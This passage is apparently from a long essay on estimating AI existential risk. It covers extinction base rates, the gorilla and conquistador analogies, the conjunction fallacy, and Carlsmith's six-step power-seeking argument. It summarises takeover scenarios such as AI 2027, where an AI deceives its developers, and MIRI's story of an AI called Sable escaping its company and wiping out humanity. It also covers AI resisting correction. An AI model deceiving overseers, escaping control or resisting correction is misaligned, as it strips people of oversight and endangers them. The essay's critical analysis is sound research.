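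Thomas has an answer that doesn't require imagining millions of planets, which may seem like cheating when we know of only one with people on it. In his example, Jill lives on Mars, which is perfectly safe, and studies the Earth. She could have found it lifeless, but she finds people and a record with few eruptions, so she reasonably concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and has the same geological data. The only important difference is that he could not have seen a lifeless Earth, and Thomas thinks that what Jack might have seen is irrelevant to what his actual evidence supports.

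People who believe in the shadow often compare it to studying centenarians. If you seek out ten 100-year-olds who all eat a Mediterranean diet, you learn nothing about the diet from their survival, because you chose them for having survived. Thomas replies that if you had picked the ten when they were young and all of them had reached 100, you would have learned a lot about the diet. Whether humanity is more like the first group or the second depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about this. His case against the shadow seems stronger, because the opposing view requires Jack and Jill to draw different conclusions from the same rocks.

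If he is right, neither the natural bound nor the calculation from past inventions that humanity has survived needs adjusting, and an optimist can answer the charge that the clean record is an illusion. But a trustworthy record may still be short, and the limit for nuclear weapons remains 2.8% a year.

There is also a reason to think humanity is hard to destroy that doesn't depend on the length of any record. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of places where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. Humanity's wide spread and its ability to recover and respond would help in many disasters involving AI, such as an accident or an engineered disease. But humans built their record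 of resilience against hazards like cold, drought and volcanic ash, which couldn't look for survivors or learn from failure.

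## "The more intelligent species takes over"

Gorillas have a long record of survival too. Their ancestors lived through ice ages, droughts and eruptions, but none of that prepared them for people. Both gorilla species are now critically endangered, and their survival over the next century depends mostly on what governments, poachers and mining companies do.

People who worry about AI rely on this comparison more than on any other. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals are stronger than us or have sharper claws, he writes, but our species is dominant because our brains can do things that theirs can't. The fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass human brains, our fate would depend on the machines in the same way.

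AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), a reference page by a research group, breaks the reasoning into steps:

1. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans usually get it, because they have greater cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" appears with greater cognitive abilities than ours, humans will lose control of the future, which will then lose most of its value.
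3. AI will be that species.

The page also includes other people's versions. Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that two species will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant one on the planet. Bostrom has used the comparison to answer people who say we could simply switch a dangerous AI off. He points out that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to switch humanity off, but failed because humans can foresee threats and plan around them.

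*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with a chapter on intelligence called "Humanity's Special Power". An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, defines intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcome. The stock market predicts share prices and a chess program steers a chess game, though neither has much in common with a brain. Minds that predict well will mostly agree, because they are predicting the same world, but minds that steer well may pursue opposite outcomes, as able generals do on opposing sides of a war. If that is right, training an AI to be more capable will make its beliefs more accurate but won't make its aims kinder.

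The argument doesn't require a hostile AI. MIRI's *The Problem* compares humans to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders neither hate nor think about. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after people invented cars. The horses that remained were still useful or belonged to somebody who loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans would last only if a superintelligent AI needed them or cared about them, and they don't expect it to do either.

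People controlled horses' lives for thousands of years before the car, and for much of that time the number of horses grew. So a species can lose control of its fate long before its numbers fall, and it may never die out.

### One ape in eight

Getting a base rate from the gorilla argument means listing the species that became much more intelligent than their neighbours and recording what happened to those neighbours. Freitas-Groff tried this in the study where he also counted dangerous inventions. He started with megafauna, animals heavier than about 45 kilograms, such as mammoths and giant ground sloths. About half of all megafauna species died out between roughly 38,000 and 2000 BC, shortly after humans arrived.

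If humans are the only species on the list, the rate is 50%. Other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the emergence of the other seven living species drove nothing to extinction. Averaged over all eight, the rate is 6.25%. He also averaged over all of the roughly 450 primate species, since many have large frontal lobes and use tools, and got a rate of about 0.1%. The table includes two other measures of the damage.

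| What died out, or is expected to | Humans as the only case | Average over 8 great apes | Average over 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The choice of reference class affects the rate far more than the choice of victims does, but the unit matters too. Two thirds of megafauna genera (groups of closely related species) died out, and there are only four great ape genera to average over, so counting by genus gives a rate of 17%.

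The 6.25% figure is an average over eight great ape species, one of which wiped out half the large animals while the other seven wiped out none. Applying it to AI therefore means giving AI a one in eight chance of being to us what humans were to the mammoth, and otherwise expecting it to be no more dangerous than the other apes. The number of great ape species is an odd reason to choose that probability. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will resemble humans in this respect should start from 25%, and someone who is sure of it should start from 50%. The choice depends on what AI systems will be able to do and what they will want, and fossils aren't evidence about either.

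Freitas-Groff's other candidates are mammals that people carried to islands, such as rats and cats. He assumes only that they brought abilities the local animals had never met, not that they were cleverer. There are many such cases, so this comes closer to a real base rate. Each introduced predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no measurable effect. This suggests that what a newcomer wants to eat matters at least as much as how intelligent it is. Intelligence isn't necessary for a catastrophe. Burrowing worms may have caused a mass extinction more than 500 million years ago, and microbes that evolved photosynthesis may have frozen the whole planet.

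These rates are also hard to turn into a forecast, because humans took thousands of years to do the damage. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would act at the pace of a biological species, which makes the human-based rates for the next fifty years roughly zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that the pace should be measured in computations instead of years. In that case, AI systems would do as much thinking within fifty years as all of humanity had done by the time the megafauna died, and the full rates apply. His weighted average was a 6.7% chance of extinction within fifty years. A geometric mean, which small figures pull down further, was 0.5%.

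He did the same for the share of resources that the more intelligent species takes. By his figures, people use about half the world's land, or 15% of its surface including the oceans. People and their livestock make up 4% of the world's animals by weight, and 0.016% of all living matter. When he averages over apes and primates as before, the mean share after fifty years is 6.0%, slightly below the figure for extinction. Over the whole lifetime of a species, the mean share is 12%, above the 8.9% for extinction.

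When Freitas-Groff pools all his reference classes, AI control looks much more likely than extinction. His averages range from 16 to 26% for the share of human resources that AI would control, and from 0.03 to 4% for the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2070. But most of that gap comes from classes other than species, such as the wealth of governments and companies compared with that of individuals.

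A simpler reason to think that loss of control is the more common outcome is that every species humans wiped out had first lost control of its future, and many surviving species have lost it too. Land and weight are poor measures of this kind of power, because people could decide what happens to gorillas without farming any of their forest.

### Chimpanzees and mice

A natural objection is that intelligence doesn't usually give one animal power over another. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. AI Impacts adds that elephants don't clearly dominate moths. A reader of the magazine The Argument brought up *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria, which people would love to get rid of but are nowhere near eliminating.

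These examples refute the first of AI Impacts' steps as a general rule about animals. Defenders of the argument can instead claim that power comes with the ability to make long plans, invent tools and pass on what one has learned, and that only humans have had enough of that ability. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, but it leaves humans as the only member of the reference class.

The mosquito is also an encouraging example only if humans are like mosquitoes. Mosquitoes are tiny, and they breed faster than people can kill them. An adult human weighs enough to count as megafauna and takes about two decades to grow up. On the other hand, there are eight billion of us spread across every continent, and unlike mammoths, we can discuss a threat and plan a response.

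The philosopher Magnus Vinding disputes the narrower claim in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He argues that the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is a step from zero to one, which can't be repeated, because humans have symbolic language and a culture that accumulates over generations and chimpanzees don't. An AI could be much better at using both, but humans would still have them. Carlsmith similarly suggests in a footnote that a single person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If so, much of the power we attribute to the human brain comes from what millions of people have worked out and written down.

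This is a good objection to the claim that brains alone explain human dominance. It is less reassuring about AI, because AI systems learn from the same written record and have already taken in more of it than anybody could read in a lifetime. People were also hunting mammoths when they had stone-tipped spears and no writing, and one side can win a contest without having an ability that the other lacks entirely. MIRI expects a superintelligent AI to defeat humanity for the same reason that a 21st-century army would defeat an 11th-century one, and both armies have language and culture. It asks the reader to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as normal, and would therefore get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, so they would not make discoveries ten thousand times as fast.

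Another objection is that the causes of past extinctions may not apply to AI. People ate many of the animals that died out, which an AI system would have no reason to do, and brought diseases and predators to others. Scientists still argue about how much a changing climate contributed. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting, disease and over-harvesting all involve a species expanding and using its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that people fear the same from AI. That is fair, but the reference class then depends on whether AI systems would expand in this way, which is the question in dispute. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate others. It describes checkpoints on any path to extinction by a rogue AI, and argues that people could use them to tell when the risk was becoming more pressing.

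Other kinds of human may be a closer comparison than mammoths, since they lived as our ancestors did and wanted the same things. A commenter on kpurens's post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* counts perhaps a dozen human-like species over the last several million years, of which only ours is left. Freitas-Groff, replying to a reader who made a similar case, said the true rate was very unclear but probably close to his rate for species in general, and he gave the species class more weight as a result. But nobody knows how most of these species ended. Some died out before modern humans could have met them, and the Neanderthals partly merged with our ancestors, so most people alive today carry a little of their DNA.

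### A successor that people build

Carlsmith considers a different objection more important than the one about mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI. Bostrom says in his gorilla passage that we have one advantage, since "we get to make the first move". Freitas-Groff also sees this as a reason his species rates might be too high, although on balance he leans towards thinking they are too low.

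An optimist could go further and propose another reference class, the animals that people have bred. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the ones that behaved, and none of the dozens of species in this class has taken over from people. But all of them are less intelligent than their breeders, so they are evidence only that people can shape the aims of creatures they can outwit.

MIRI answers that companies "grow" AI systems rather than design them in the ordinary sense. Engineers write the training procedure but can't say why the finished system makes a given choice. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured only passing on genes but produced people with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served them well until they invented junk food. Similarly, training might give an AI aims that match its developers' wishes only under training conditions. MIRI adds that a tamer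 who teaches a tiger not to eat him hasn't made the tiger want him to live.

Carlsmith calls the comparison with evolution "somewhat sobering" but doesn't treat it as conclusive. Evolution is also a single case, and dog breeding is a better match in one respect, because breeders look at the results and choose, as AI developers do. To find out which comparison is closer, researchers can train AI systems and check how the systems' aims carry over to new situations, which is more promising than looking for more examples from animals.

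### Cortés and his allies

Some writers on AI prefer to compare it with colonial conquest, where both sides were human and the records are better. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) collected three cases in which a small force from far away subdued much larger societies. He wanted to correct the assumption that an AI must be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over.

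Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies at the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. The allies made his army comparable in size to the Aztecs'. Francisco Pizarro entered the much bigger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period.

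Historians and Kokotajlo's readers disagree about why these men won. Smallpox killed huge numbers of Aztecs and much of their chain of command before the last assault. In the Inca empire it killed the emperor and his successor, and two surviving sons were fighting over the throne when Pizarro arrived. A sceptic can therefore credit smallpox with the conquests in America, but it can't explain Albuquerque's success around the Indian Ocean, where people had lived with the disease for centuries. His success probably owed more to ships and naval guns. Allies were indispensable in Mexico, and some writers stress knowledge. *predictions questions about conquistadors*, which records predictions made before checking the histories, gives an 80% chance that the Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics much less well than the Spaniards understood theirs.

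Each explanation has a different implication for AI. If disease decided the conquests, they are a poor precedent, except for an AI that could create a disease. If alliances decided them, an AI might gain power by exploiting people's quarrels, without needing an army of robots. None of the explanations depends on a difference in biological intelligence, because Spaniards were no cleverer than Aztecs. The cases support the claim that better technology and planning can beat greater numbers, which is only one part of the gorilla argument.

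They are also three hand-picked successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four of them survived. Calculating a base rate would require listing the failures too, and deciding whether a trading post or a lost colony counts as an attempt at conquest. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, selects the opposite kind of case. It argues that groups and species with conflicting aims have often reached arrangements that weren't catastrophic for anyone, and that humans and AI probably would too. But in its examples each party is powerful enough to hurt the other, and the worry about superintelligence is that humans would be too weak to hurt it.

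The losers' fates varied. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* notes that the Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, won exemptions from tribute, somewhat better jobs, and the right to bear arms and keep their own names. The Spaniards still broke their treaties with them and ruled the whole region. More than a million people in Mexico speak the Aztecs' language today, so even this catastrophe, which killed enormous numbers of people and left the survivors without control, was not an extinction.

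### An analogy with an argument behind it

The species pattern is an analogy rather than a base rate, because only one species on the list transformed the planet. It supports the conclusion that a large advantage in intelligence and culture has, at least once, given one kind of creature power over nearly all the others, although none of them intended it. That is enough to answer someone who thinks such a thing couldn't happen, but not to estimate a probability, even though many AI specialists who expect the worst start from this analogy.

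The probability has to come from the causal argument behind the analogy, and some people who use the analogy agree. MIRI lists overreliance on analogies among the common errors in thinking about AI. Carlsmith still tells people that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans" when he has only a couple of sentences, though he calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight" and soon moves on from it in his report.

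Carlsmith's main claim is that power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI system that makes plans and understands how the world works would have a reason to gain power and keep it. If its goals conflicted with ours, it would also have a reason to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He breaks the argument into six steps, from whether such systems will be possible to whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, and gives each a rough probability. In 2021 he put the chance that all six would hold by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. By catastrophe he meant the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is broader than extinction.

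Readers can dispute each of those steps separately, which they can't do with the gorilla comparison. The philosopher David Thorstad, for instance, disputes the claim that agents with many different goals would seek power. Several researchers have tried to prove versions of it mathematically, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to their theorems. If he is right, people worried about AI need better evidence that AI systems would seek power, and the history of other species can't provide it.

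## Detailed scenarios of how AI goes wrong or right

Other writers on AI supply the dates, companies and characters that Carlsmith's six steps leave out. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the phrase "outside view", published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two others. By March 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that programs better than any human and is using it to speed up the company's research. By the autumn its staff have evidence that the newest system is deceiving them, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, researchers build a system whose reasoning they can read, and a small group of people stays in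 control.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, secretly gathers money and helpers, and eventually wipes out humanity.

A story like this can't be more probable than the bare claim that AI might escape human control, though many people find it more convincing. Every way for AI to take over after a committee's vote in 2027 is also a way for AI to take over. The probability falls quickly as details are added. If a story has ten independent yes-or-no details, each as likely to be wrong as right, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024.

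### An invasion of Poland

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which people judged two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In the most famous experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They then chose which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each description fitted Linda. Bank teller seems an odd job for her, and the mention of feminism makes the description fit better.

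Adding a plausible cause to a forecast can have the same effect. In July 1982 the two psychologists tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

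The causal link seems to account for much of the error. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers gave the age to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who read about the invasion start from how likely a break would be after an invasion, then adjust too little for how unlikely the invasion is.

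The two groups in Istanbul can't both have been right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Analysts who saw the bare question may have given too low a figure because they never thought of Poland. Someone who has never imagined how an AI could escape from a company may make the same mistake, and a detailed story could correct it. But anyone who raises their estimate after reading the story should raise it for escapes in general, and give the particular escape in the story a lower probability than that.

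Later research has confirmed the Linda result but found the effect less dependable with other descriptions. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 people online how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. Answers averaged about 10 in the group asked about "bank tellers" and 19 in the group asked about "bank tellers and feminists". The fallacy did not appear for James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family, where the answers averaged 18 for "Republicans" and 15 for "Republicans and artists".

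The error rate depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compares earlier results for problems of this kind. The error rate was 87% when people ranked statements by likelihood, 70% when they rated each from 0 to 100, and 22% when they pictured 100 people and counted. Payment helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) pooled studies of 3,276 people and found that payment multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4. Skill may also help, since *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) found that superforecasters did at least as well as other people on tests of coherent judgement.

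Much of this work uses personality sketches and games of chance, so there is less evidence about forecasts of world events than the fallacy's fame suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* nevertheless applies the fallacy to predictions about technology and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds.

### Too many ways for Canada to break up

Companies hire consultants to run scenario exercises, in which managers imagine several futures in detail. The consultants present these exercises as a cure for overconfidence (Econlib 2006). Philip Tetlock tried them on the political experts from his long forecasting tournament and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

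In one exercise, held around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts how likely Canada was to break up. Their first probabilities added up to 1, as they should when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. Tetlock then divided the outcomes into more specific stories, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling, and asked for a probability for each. In the book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that the total rose to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes, the flexible thinkers who had forecast best in the tournament.

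When the foxes adjusted their probabilities to add up to 1 again, they did not return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. The foxes had moved probability towards vivid events that never happened. Hedgehogs were harder to mislead because they dismissed strange possibilities from the start.

In a chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for people forecasting outside their field, and larger for stories about change than for stories about things staying the same. More detail made the effect worse. LeCompte says there is limited evidence that the exercises harm accuracy. The exercises also helped when the subject was the past, because experts who reimagined the earlier situation remembered their own forecasts more honestly.

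These results should worry people who specialise in AI risk. They know the subject, they have imagined more ways for AI to go wrong than anybody else, and their stories are about enormous change. The same applies to people who spend their days imagining cures for every disease. Either group could write down a probability for each separate future it has pictured, including those in which little happens, and check that the total is no more than 100%.

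### What makes a good story

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom gave another reason to distrust scenarios. He coined the term "good-story bias" for the tendency to find a future more plausible when it would make a better story. He points out that nobody makes films about humanity suddenly going extinct, although this may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

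Yudkowsky quotes this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* and argues that even the most careful novelist is not forecasting. A forecaster can give one outcome 30% and another 20%, or admit to not knowing. A novelist has to pick one outcome and fill in details as small as the colour of the heroine's earrings. Yudkowsky objects to opening a conversation about AI by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, because people then argue about that one future without asking what evidence there is for singling it out from countless others. He thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is that they stop people from using their own imaginations.

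Yudkowsky also noticed that people who don't believe a film still cite it as if it were history. They answer a remark about advanced AI by asking whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He once caught himself doing this in a discussion of brain implants. Somebody said that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had the most advanced implants and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then remembered that the character was fictional.

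Besides the story of Sable, the book he later wrote with Nate Soares includes parables at the start of several chapters. In one, birdlike aliens care intensely whether a nest holds the correct number of stones. The parable explains well how values that seem obvious to one species may mean nothing to another kind of mind. But it isn't evidence that AI systems will have alien values, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided what the aliens would think. A reader of another of Yudkowsky's fictional dialogues accused him of committing the fallacy he had warned about.

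Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will follow Sable's path. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves. This is a reasonable defence of the story, but it means their confidence has to come from the argument that a superintelligent AI would be both much stronger than humanity and opposed to it, and the story assumes both.

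The same objections apply to hopeful stories. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, researchers catch the AI lying just in time, the committee votes narrowly for caution, and the safer design works. Plenty of films end that way. A future in which AI improves for decades and causes a long series of medium-sized problems would bore an audience, and so would one in which everybody dies before anyone notices a danger, but that doesn't make either less likely.

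Many optimists say only that people will notice the problems and solve them in time. This claim is more probable than any single story of how they do so, because it covers thousands of different paths. But its lack of detail also makes it easy to overlook how much has to go right on each path.

### Checking *AI 2027* against events

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. One coherent scenario is enough to answer someone who says AI could never take over. Writing it out month by month also exposes gaps, because the writer has to decide who owns the chips, how fast research goes and what the government knows at each date.

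Readers can also check a dated story against what happens and find it wrong, which is a merit in a forecast. Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, anticipated American restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. That is a good record for one story by one person, and it partly explains why *AI 2027* got so much attention.

The authors' median forecasts were always later than the dates in the story. When they published it, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date he thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after, was 2028. Lifland's median for an AI that programs better than the best humans was 2030. Both moved their forecasts later during 2025. By the end of that year they were forecasting a milestone they call the automated coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to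 write software. Kokotajlo's median for that was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Three months later they reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Both rely heavily on the research group METR's measure of the longest programming tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person takes. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. After looking at newer models and METR's improved data, Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time to four months and Lifland changed his to four and a half.

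Part of Kokotajlo's revision came from measurements, and part came from his judgement of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because the model had impressed him. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

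Later in 2026 the forecasters changed their method, putting the most weight on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates moved slightly earlier again. They also graded the original story, estimating that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the story's pace, depending on what they counted, up from roughly 65% in the spring. The chapter on early 2026, about AI taking over programming, had matched events well. In the chapter on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects, which does not appear to have happened. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it.

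"On track, but slower" sounds like an excuse Tetlock often heard from his experts after a failed forecast, that they had been right about everything except the timing. But AI Futures Project puts a number on "slower" and works out a new date from it. At three quarters of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and everyone will be able to see whether it does. The test is weaker because the forecasters score their own forecasts and have since specified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow it down and the dates pass, the forecasters will be able to cite this condition to excuse the miss.

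Even if all of the scenario's predictions about programming came true, they would not confirm either ending, because whether an AI system lies to its makers and whether it kills anyone are separate details, each with its own probability.

### Six steps at 80%

Suppose a story about AI going wrong has six independent steps and you think each is 80% likely. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, even though the whole story seems plausible because each step does. The same calculation applies to a hopeful story in which somebody notices the problem, managers listen, researchers find a solution, it works well enough to use, competitors adopt it, and the people in charge of the resulting AI behave decently.

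Yudkowsky has warned that this calculation is easy to abuse, and calls the abuse the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 74%.

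Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* grants that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's mistake was in the probabilities he gave the last two stages. They should have taken into account that a Trump who had won the first four would be a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose there is a 60% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, in which case all six steps of the bad story are certain to happen. There is a 40% chance that it is manageable, in which case each step independently has a 50% chance of happening. Today, each step has an 80% chance (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), as before. But each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next one more likely.

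| Step | Chance of getting this far if the steps are independent | Chance of this step once the earlier ones have happened | Chance of getting this far if the steps are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 88% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 93% | 65% |
| 4 | 41% | 96% | 63% |
| 5 | 33% | 98% | 61% |
| 6 | 26% | 99% | 61% |

Most people would hesitate to write 98% or 99% in the third column, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky thinks this reluctance lets a sceptic make almost anything look improbable by adding steps. He also complains that people forget other routes to the same result. If a second, independent story leads to the same disaster and also has a 26% chance, the chance that at least one comes true is 46%.

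Yudkowsky's post also attacked Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved. Kaufman replied that he had already made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that the other routes people had suggested were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project remembered its top forecasters using the method all the time. Kaufman's argument is stronger, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so a critic has to show which number is too low or which route is missing.

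The number of steps in an argument depends partly on how it is presented. Bostrom's 2002 paper ends with an eleven-step argument about how evolution among future minds could eliminate everything people value. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, the whole argument would have a 31% chance. But one step only distinguishes two meanings of a word and another describes how slowly humans reproduce, so neither is a reason to discount the conclusion.

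Conversely, someone who wants a disaster to look likely can list alternative routes to it instead of steps. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 65%. Some of those routes may deserve only 0.1%, but people are reluctant to use such extreme numbers, and this inflates the answer. Tetlock's experts inflated their forecasts about Canada in much the same way.

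Carlsmith's 2021 estimate is the most careful attempt to do this for AI. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column, derived from his numbers, gives the chance that the chain breaks at each step.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Chance that the chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and understand the world well enough to seek power | 65% | 35% |
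| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 13% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 31% |
| Some systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 7% |
| They go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |

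The product is about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to every step (and capping the last at 100%) raises it to 13%, and subtracting ten lowers it to under 2%. Modest changes of mind could therefore produce Carlsmith's own later figure of more than 10%. His estimate also covers only one kind of catastrophe and leaves out others, such as a war that people fight with AI weapons.

The table is also a forecast of how things go well. Carlsmith gave about a 50% chance that either such systems won't be feasible by 2070 or nobody will have much reason to build them. A reader who is now certain of the first two steps but otherwise agrees with him should put the risk at about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement will be about the two steps he put at 40%, which are how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power and whether people could stop it if it did. If the same reader raised both of those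 to 80%, the risk would be about 40%.

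## Whether any reference class fits AI, and how to combine several

Carlsmith chose the probability of each step by judgement. A forecaster who prefers to start from a base rate must first choose a reference class for AI, and Freitas-Groff's counts show how much the estimate depends on that choice. His categories of threatening inventions suggest an extinction risk of about 4.5%, the great apes suggest 6.25%, and humans on their own suggest 50%. These figures are compatible because they describe different classes, and AI arguably belongs to all of them.

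The logician John Venn described this reference class problem in 1866. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo. A thousand people attended, but only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in without paying is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

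The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which you have reliable statistics. That rules out the whole crowd, but it doesn't settle whether to use Scouts or Canadians, since neither group contains the other. The narrowest class, Canadian Scouts, contains only Alfred. Reichenbach's followers hold that nobody can infer anything in such a case, whereas *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that people often can. Alfred's case happens to have a definite answer. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must have been a Canadian Scout. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, so he paid and is innocent.

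No reference class fits AI neatly. The narrowest class, machines more capable than people at nearly everything, has no past members. The next broader classes include new technologies, newly dominant species and predicted catastrophes, and none of these contains the others.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem arises in some form on every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies. A person who gives AI a 10% chance of disaster on a hunch still had to decide which facts about AI the hunch should depend on.

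Roth and Tolbert offer a solution for people who make many predictions. Suppose two computer models use different reference classes to predict which patients will return to hospital, and they disagree about 500 people. The hospital can count how many of the 500 come back and correct whichever model was further off. Two models therefore can't both fit the data and go on disagreeing about a large share of patients. But Roth and Tolbert say this doesn't help with a single case, and humanity will build its first superhuman AI only once.

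### Reference class tennis

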